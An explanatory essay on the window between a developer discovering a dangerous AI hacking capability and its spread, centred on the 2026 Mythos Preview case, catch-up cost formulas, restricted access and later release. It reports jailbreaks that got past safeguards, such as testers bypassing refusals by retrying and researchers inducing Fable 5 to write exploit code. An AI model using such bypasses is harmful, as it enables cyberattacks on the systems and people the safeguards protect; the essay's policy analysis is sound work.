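# Can the first developer of a dangerous AI capability keep it private, and how long before others have it?

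## What is the window between discovery and proliferation?

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April it announced the model but gave access only to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing the flaws. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

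The window is the time between a developer's discovery that its model can do something dangerous and the proliferation of that ability. Proliferation means that malicious or careless people can use the ability without the developer's permission or its safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop misuse). The discoverer is usually a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The length of the window depends on what that company does, how fast others catch up, and which events count as the beginning and the end.

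### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A constraint is whatever currently stops a particular person from doing a particular harm, such as a lack of expertise or materials. In one biology study that CSIS uses as an example, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when researchers put 153 participants in a real laboratory, with models from mid-2025, they found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The models had supplied written knowledge, but the bench work remained as hard as before. Hacking has fewer physical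 constraints because all the work happens on computers.

A developer finds out what its model can do by setting it tasks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this. The team put a piece of software and its source code in a container with no internet connection, then gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check, and reported either nothing or a bug with a demonstration of how to exploit it. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial bugs, and human specialists checked the most severe ones. The specialists gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. The team preferred unknown flaws to known ones because the model could not have memorised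 them.

Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attack code 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning, a weakened constraint in the sense above. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody had explicitly trained the model for this. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a developer may have a dangerous capability for a while before it knows.

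The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models, using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. That range imitates a small and weakly defended company, so success on it is limited evidence about well-defended targets. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one in every completed run. That range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

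### Closed and open weights

A developer's options for dealing with a dangerous capability depend on who holds the weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains why the difference between closed and open-weight models matters for misuse. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters when somebody finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily,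 and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. AISI also credits open weights with real benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

### Degrees of privacy

"Private" can mean several things. From most to least private:

1. The developer keeps the model's existence secret.
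2. Outsiders know that the model exists, but the developer withholds it.
3. Vetted organisations can use the model (restricted access).
4. Anybody can use the model through a service with safeguards.
5. Anybody can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

Real cases do not follow this list neatly in order. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic's announcement, that the company had left a draft blog post about Mythos in a publicly searchable data store. Early-access customers were already testing the model. Anthropic had therefore begun restricted access before the public knew the model existed, and it kept control of the model after the leak.

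A developer can also release a single model at two levels of access at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved users only and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. According to mythos.one, an unofficial reference site, the release was on 9 June, and Fable 5 passes high-risk requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to an older model. The public could therefore use the new model for most purposes but not for hacking.

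The flaws that a model finds are another, separate secret. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. For some of these, Carlini and colleagues published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document that lets them prove later what they knew without revealing it now.

The window can close while the first developer is still keeping its model private. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but on 30 April the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed to a new AISI evaluation that had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws. He added that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

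### Where the idea comes from

The window is the time between the discovery of a dangerous AI capability and its spread to malicious actors. Researchers described it before any model made it urgent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) called it a "critical period" for regulation and defence. The paper explains that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of a given level, while the biggest spenders move on to a higher one. It applies to computing power many ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, 2020), which examined what follows when AI systems need less data to reach a given performance. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called much the same interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to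 AI misuse*. She argued against trying to stop the spread of such capabilities indefinitely, and her term emphasises what society does with the time. By July 2026 AISI was measuring how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking and describing that gap as "preparation time" for defenders.

### When the window opens

These papers differ on when the window begins, and Pilz and colleagues give two starting points in the same paper. Their discussion starts the critical period at the "first discovery" of a capability, while their conclusion starts it when laboratories disclose the capability. This may just be loose wording, but the two dates can be weeks or months apart, and in between only the developer and anyone it has told can prepare.

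The window could arguably start even earlier, when training ends. The capability exists from then on, and anyone who stole the weights would have it even if the developer had not noticed it. But nobody can prepare for the danger until someone notices it, and outsiders have trouble establishing when training ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely, the first time it had done so for any model. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Anthropic did not give the day training ended, though the draft that leaked on 26 March described training as complete.

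Counting from the tests fits the word "discovery" better, but a discovery of this sort is seldom a single event. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues described about a month of findings, which puts the first around early March, and testers with a better set-up might have got there sooner. Pilz and colleagues warn that testers may also miss some dangerous capabilities, which become apparent only once a model is broadly available. In that case proliferation comes before discovery and there is no window. Toner raises a similar possibility, that someone could invent a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

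The moment when outsiders learn of the capability is easier to date, but they do not all learn at once. By 7 April, many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and the company had been in discussions with US officials. A hospital outside the programme learned of the capability from the announcement, or at best from the earlier news of the leak. The hospital's window was therefore shorter than that of a partner such as Microsoft.

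Toner puts the start before all of these events. Her buffer can begin as soon as somebody can clearly forecast the capability, even if no model has it yet. Her example is AI that helps novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind, so she concluded that the buffer had already begun. Starting from a forecast gives defenders more time, but they will sometimes prepare for a danger that arrives late or not at all.

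### When the window closes

The window could plausibly end as early as the day a rival reaches the same level, because the first developer's restraint alone can no longer contain the capability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a multi-stage simulation of an attack on a company, and that it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on isolated expert-level tasks. AISI saw the result as part of a broader trend in which hacking skill emerges as a by-product of general improvement, which suggests that more rivals will follow. But a rival that puts working safeguards on its model has not handed the capability to criminals, so for anyone worried mainly about misuse, the window lasts longer than the rival's arrival date implies.

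If safeguards are what keep a criminal from using the capability, the window closes when he can get around them. This end point is the closest to what proliferation means, but it is the hardest to date, because a trick may work for some requests and fail for others, and the developer may block it a week later. Test scores don't settle the date either. AISI tested the two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. Attackers can also lose access gained this way. Nolan recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a campaign to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations before the company detected it. Over the following ten days, Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, ending the group's access at least through those accounts.

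The window ends most clearly when a model's weights are released, since nobody can recall them, but a release may come in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The weights were out by 5 November, the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Not everyone who downloads the model can run it at home, because it has 3 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. A bigger problem with using open weights as the end point is that the capability may spread sooner, since somebody who has stolen a closed model's weights, or found a reliable way past its safeguards, does not need to wait for an open model.

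### One case, several lengths

The dates for Mythos Preview and the models that followed it give very different windows:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 0 | – |
| 26 March | A leak reveals that the model exists | 30 | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its capability | 42 | 0 |
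| 30 April | AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 is comparable is public | 65 | 23 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release with safeguards | 105 | 63 |
| 5 November | The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are available | 254 | 212 |

The window lasted 23 days if measured from the announcement to the arrival of a comparable rival, and 254 days if measured from internal use to open weights. Both figures are valid, but they suit different questions. The rival's arrival is the better endpoint for judging how long one company's restraint could matter by itself. For unsupervised misuse, the better measure runs from the day defenders learned of the problem to the release of open weights. That window was about seven months for most defenders and somewhat longer for Anthropic's partners.

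The November date is probably an upper limit. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with Anthropic's June model, not with Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, an earlier open-weight model may have matched Mythos Preview before November. AISI published its comparison on 8 December, nearly five weeks after the weights became available, so a defender waiting for an official measurement would have learned about a month late that the window had closed.

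## Why do the biggest spenders meet a dangerous capability first, and why does it spread?

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, so the companies that spend the most are likely to be the first to find that a model can do something dangerous. Others follow as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues turned this argument into a simple formal model, which helps estimate how long the window before others catch up should last.

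### From money to performance

A developer spends i dollars on computation. The number of operations it gets is b = f_h(i), where f_h is the price performance of hardware. Training turns those operations into performance, p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips do more work per dollar over time and training methods improve, so the same spending buys more performance each year.

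Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as finding a flaw in a browser. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a capability once its performance passes some level, though they warn that capabilities can appear abruptly and are hard to predict.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen sharply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

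### The access effect and the performance effect

As efficiency rises, reaching a given level of performance takes less spending, so more developers can afford a capability that requires that level. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer whose spending stays the same can also reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3, but it does much better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

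Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with three developers: a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a small company, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a dangerous "Capability X". Efficiency then improves and all three can train better models, but only the large investor's model has Capability X. After efficiency improves further, the secondary actor can train a model with Capability X, and later the individual can too. By then the large investor has moved far past Capability X and may have discovered another dangerous capability, which will spread in the same way.

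This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that developers can use only models they train themselves.

### How long does a follower take?

Pilz and colleagues put no dates on these steps, but a short calculation can. It is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g each year for everyone, and a follower has 1/R of the leader's budget. On the day the leader discovers a capability, the follower can afford only 1/R of the effective computation it needs, meaning computation adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. After T years, efficiency has multiplied the follower's effective computation by g^T. The follower arrives when g^T = R, so:

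T = ln R / ln g

A reasonable starting value for g is 4. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, which multiply to 3.9. With g = 4, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the capability about 1.7 years after the leader, and one with a hundredth about 3.3 years after. Each further tenfold cut in the budget adds another 1.7 years. If the leader spent $1 billion, someone with $1,000 would get there about ten years later.

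Followers' budgets usually grow too. If the follower's budget grows by a factor h each year, T becomes ln R / ln(gh). A follower that doubles its spending every year (h = 2) reaches the capability after 2.2 years instead of 3.3, or after 1.1 years instead of 1.7.

The formula can also be used to calculate R from the delay, since R = g^T. If a follower arrives six months after the leader and g is 4, R is 2, so the follower is doing as well as if it had half the leader's effective computation, whatever its actual budget.

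### How fast does training get cheaper?

The answer depends heavily on g, which nobody knows very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times, while *The Closing Window* (2026) puts it at 3 to 60 times. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that it was about 4 times, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) noted that estimates from different sources still differed by an order of magnitude. These figures exclude hardware, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates improves by about 1.3 times a year.

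*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), one of the more careful estimates, found that the computation needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. The paper used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computation when the training recipe stays the same. The slope was 0.168 points per unit of log computation. The best models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that extra computation did not explain. To get that gain from computation alone, a developer would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much. The estimate is fragile, because the factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama generation is used to calculate the slope.

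For proliferation, the most relevant rate is how quickly others can reach a capability level that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to measure this directly. For each of several levels, it took the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the required computation fell. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year by a weighted average, and 16 by the median. This catch-up rate can be higher than the rate of progress at the frontier, partly because followers can learn from the leader's model and already know that the goal is possible.

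In the comments on the full LessWrong post, one critic objected that the lines for different capability levels implied falls of anywhere from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The critic also suspected that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Removing two of those models lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, since newer models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks. Yet the critic's own forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13 times in a year, close to the median.

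Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate is meant to cover all stages of training. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, which leaves few data points for any long trend. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the computation, which would imply a fall by a factor of more than 200 million each year.

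Putting these rates into the formula, with 1.3 a year for hardware and constant budgets, gives the following delays:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Basis | Follower with 1/10 of the budget | Follower with 1/100 of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 29 months | 58 months |
| 6× | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 13 months | 27 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 11 months | 22 months |
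| 16× | MIRI's median | 9 months | 18 months |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 7 months | 13 months |

The rate may also differ between skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training, the first and general stage of training. Limits fitted to older models still held well for newer ones on four of six tests, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. If hacking is more like mathematics than like the other tests, other developers will catch up in hacking sooner than a general average suggests.

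Even the fast rates in the table cannot explain how closely some followers trail the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' computation. Yet open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of general capability. For a follower with a tenth of the computation to catch up in four months, g would have to be 1,000. Training runs may be closer in size than total computation budgets, which could explain part of the short lag. Followers probably also get help that the simple model leaves out, such as distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

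### Unequal budgets and secret methods

The leading developers' budgets are growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on computation is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

This growth gives the leader a longer head start on the next capability, but it doesn't delay a follower in reaching one the leader has already found, because the level the follower must reach stays the same. Suppose g is 4, the leader's budget grows fourfold a year and the follower's doubles. Then R doubles every year, and each year's new discoveries take the follower four months longer to reach than the previous year's. Pilz and colleagues expect that leaders can keep up such exponential growth only for a limited time.

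Leaders also keep some of their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. To find out how much these secrets matter, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the performance, training computation, release date and developer of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, computation accounted for 80–90% of performance. This is good evidence that the biggest spenders reach new levels first, at least on the study's exam-style benchmark.

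Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The least computation a major developer needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and proprietary techniques contributed about as much to this drop as techniques shared across the field. Leaving hardware aside, a follower that gets only the shared half of these gains would take roughly twice as long as the formula suggests.

A developer's secret methods eventually spread, though. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, several other developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less computation. Even a follower that learned a new method instantly would need perhaps three months for a training run.

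Small developers may benefit less from efficiency gains even when everyone knows the methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with the Transformer and with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a developer with a small budget gained less from it. If most efficiency gains are like this, g is lower for poor followers than for rich ones and the window is longer than the table implies. But these experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates its results across five orders of magnitude of computation.

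### Ceilings and thresholds

Leaders can also reach a point where better performance helps them little. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by spending more on it. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a ceiling like this weakens the performance effect and leaves the access effect unchanged. Followers therefore reach Capability X no sooner than they would without the ceiling, but the leader has a smaller advantage when they do.

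In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that something similar will happen with language models in general. They compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. They measured performance by prediction error, which falls more and more slowly as computation grows. The gap in error between the two developers' models widens, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older estimate of how error falls with computation, the peak comes after about ten years.

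Whether small developers therefore catch up depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score capped at 100%, but can last forever on a measure without one. The same two models can converge on one measure and not on the other. If one model gets each step of a task wrong 0.1% of the time and another 0.2%, they look almost equal step by step, but the first has an even chance of completing a task of about 690 steps and the second one of only about 350.

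Both kinds of measure matter for dangerous capabilities. A criminal who needs only one working exploit for an unpatched program gains little from a model that could find ten more, so a follower's model may be as useful to him as the leader's. A long attack on a well-defended network is more like the 690-step task, and the leader's model may remain much more dangerous for that kind of attack.

The spread is less predictable because language models have sometimes gained a skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, after only a small increase in computation. The leader may be the only developer with a dangerous capability until a follower crosses a similar threshold. But a follower's model just below that threshold may appear harmless in tests and need only a small improvement to gain the whole capability, so its past scores on that skill would give little warning.

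### Dangerous models that are cheap to train

Some dangerous capabilities may be developed without a large budget. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. A university group could afford to train such a model, so it might discover the capability before any frontier developer does. A regulator that watched only the largest training runs would miss that model.

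The formula is little help in such cases, because money was never the main obstacle. A lack of expertise or specialised data is more likely to slow others down, and the delay may be short. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing the next version, AlphaFold 2, within seven months of its release, despite little public information about how it worked. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. The hacking skill of Mythos Preview fits that expectation, since it came from general improvements rather than a specialised tool.

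### Capabilities that nobody notices in time

A developer that is first to train a model with a dangerous capability gets no private period if its tests miss the capability before release. Better tests would not always help, because some capabilities emerge only later, as people discover ways to get more out of a trained model, such as better prompts, tools that the model can use, or further training on a particular skill. A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, cited in Epoch AI's essay, found that individual techniques usually improved performance by as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 30 would. Users can also apply more computation to a problem, for instance by letting the model make many attempts and checking each one. Fogelson and colleagues report that this generally improves performance over a substantial range before the returns diminish.

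Suppose someone publishes a technique worth a tenfold increase in computation. Models trained with a tenth of the computation that a dangerous capability used to require could then gain that capability immediately. With g = 4, cheaper training alone would have taken 1.7 years to have the same effect. The owner of the largest model gets no head start, because everyone learns of the technique at the same time and many people have already downloaded suitable open-weight models.

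## Will the first developer choose to hold the capability back?

The first developer can keep a capability private only if it doesn't release the model immediately. In the clearest case so far, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released no model of that class to the public until 9 June, 63 days later. Anthropic waited voluntarily, and under its and OpenAI's safety policies, the next such decision would also be largely voluntary.

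### Reasons to wait and reasons to release

A developer has selfish reasons to hold a dangerous model back as well as public-spirited ones. If criminals used its model to shut down hospitals, the developer could expect lawsuits, stricter regulation and the loss of cautious customers such as banks. Its own systems would be at risk too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a highly skilled hacking model. Restricting access also makes a model harder to copy, since rivals without access cannot train their own models on its answers. A very large model needs many chips for each user, so a company short of chips may gain little by opening it to everyone.

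However, the developer loses sales every month it waits. It has already paid for the training, and a newer model will soon make this one obsolete. It also needs paying customers to cover its enormous computing bills, and some may leave if a rival releases a comparable model. Investors are another reason to release. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market just over a week before the June release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The timing doesn't prove the motive, but a company preparing to sell shares has an obvious interest in showing its best product.

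Developers also want the world to know they are ahead. This is a reason to announce a model, but not necessarily to release it, because a company can advertise its lead by describing a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

A rough calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how these pressures change over time. Suppose that releasing the model would add expected harm H to the world each month, that a share s of this harm would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost business, and that waiting costs the developer profit r each month. A purely selfish developer waits as long as:

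sH > r

s is small for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. When a rival releases a similar model, r rises as customers leave, and H falls if the rival's safeguards are weak, because criminals then have another source. Both changes favour release. Good safeguards on the developer's own model also lower H, so a developer that wants to release soon has a reason to build them.

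Restricted access reduces the revenue a developer loses by delaying a public release, because vetted customers can still pay. In April Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The eleven launch partners were three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Other organisations that maintain critical software brought the total to about 50 members.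 Google also trains frontier models, so Anthropic was sharing Mythos Preview with at least one competitor while keeping it from the public.

The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic explained in the system card that skills useful to defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It added in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so it went further than its own policy on catastrophic risk required.

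Anthropic never presented the restriction as permanent. In April it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try the new safeguards first on a less dangerous model from its Opus line.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. That is at least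 a thousand times the 200 or so in the programme, and far more than a company could vet one by one, as Anthropic had vetted the first partners.

### Caution or publicity?

Six days after the announcement, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the project "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper public models. If those models could already do the same work, withholding Mythos Preview kept little from attackers.

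Schneier still accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help and chain several flaws together. Aisle had matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but Schneier stressed that turning a flaw into an attack is a separate, harder step. In Anthropic's own Firefox tests, Mythos Preview had been far better at this step than its predecessor.

Outside testers have since supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. In May Anthropic collected several of their results:

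- AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.
- XBOW, a security company, called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of web exploits.
- Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.
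- Mythos Preview also did best on two new academic tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

AISI's result is the most persuasive because AISI is a government body with no product to sell. Anthropic chose which results to list and had supported the development of the two academic tests. Mozilla compared two different versions of Firefox, and some of the difference in results may come from how hard people looked. Still, so many testers would be unlikely to see a large improvement if there were none.

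These tests cannot settle why Anthropic held the model back, because a real danger can also make good publicity. Better evidence of its motives is that it gave up two months of general sales of its best model, though this sacrifice was perhaps smaller than it seems. When Anthropic released the successor models in June, it charged less than half the price of Mythos Preview for similar or somewhat better performance. Even then it was unsure of having enough computing capacity, and planned to include the new public model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks. A general release in April would therefore have meant selling a more expensive model, possibly with too few chips to serve it widely. Anthropic did not give cost as a reason for the restriction, but cost was a reason to hold the model back, as was caution.

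### From missing safeguards to general release

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it said it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that it called "robust enough for a general release". The restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, went to the Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* put the turnaround at less than three months, but only a week had passed since Anthropic last said the safeguards did not exist.

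Part of the explanation is that Anthropic accepted cruder safeguards than it wanted. On 2 June it had said that it was hard to make them both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. A week later it gave up much of the precision to release Fable 5 quickly. The model came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. They passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic knew that the classifiers would catch harmless requests too, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers hardly noticed them.

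The classifiers also looked for attempts at distillation. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they looked for requests about building cutting-edge AI too. Anthropic said it worried that copied models would spread dangerous abilities without safeguards. But such blocks also protect the company's commercial lead, so they are an easy precaution to adopt.

Anthropic had evidence that the safeguards worked:

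- Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none.
- One outside partner sent harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.
- In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade them in those tests.

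AISI, however, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used one on a large scale. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

On 2 June, Anthropic described Fable's safeguards as undeveloped, which is harder to explain. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), governments and private testers had been attacking the safeguards for weeks before the launch, so they must have existed in some form by then. They may have passed their decisive tests only in the last week before the launch, or Anthropic may have been judging them by a higher standard than the one it finally applied.

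Competition may also have sped up the release. GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview at finding flaws, had already been generally available for at least 40 days. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. But Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

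Three days after the release, the US government overruled the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had told Anthropic in a letter to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because researchers at Amazon had reported getting around Fable 5's safeguards. They had induced the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

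Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same, and that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, all frontier developers would have to stop releasing new ones. It still supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases if the process was transparent and fair. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

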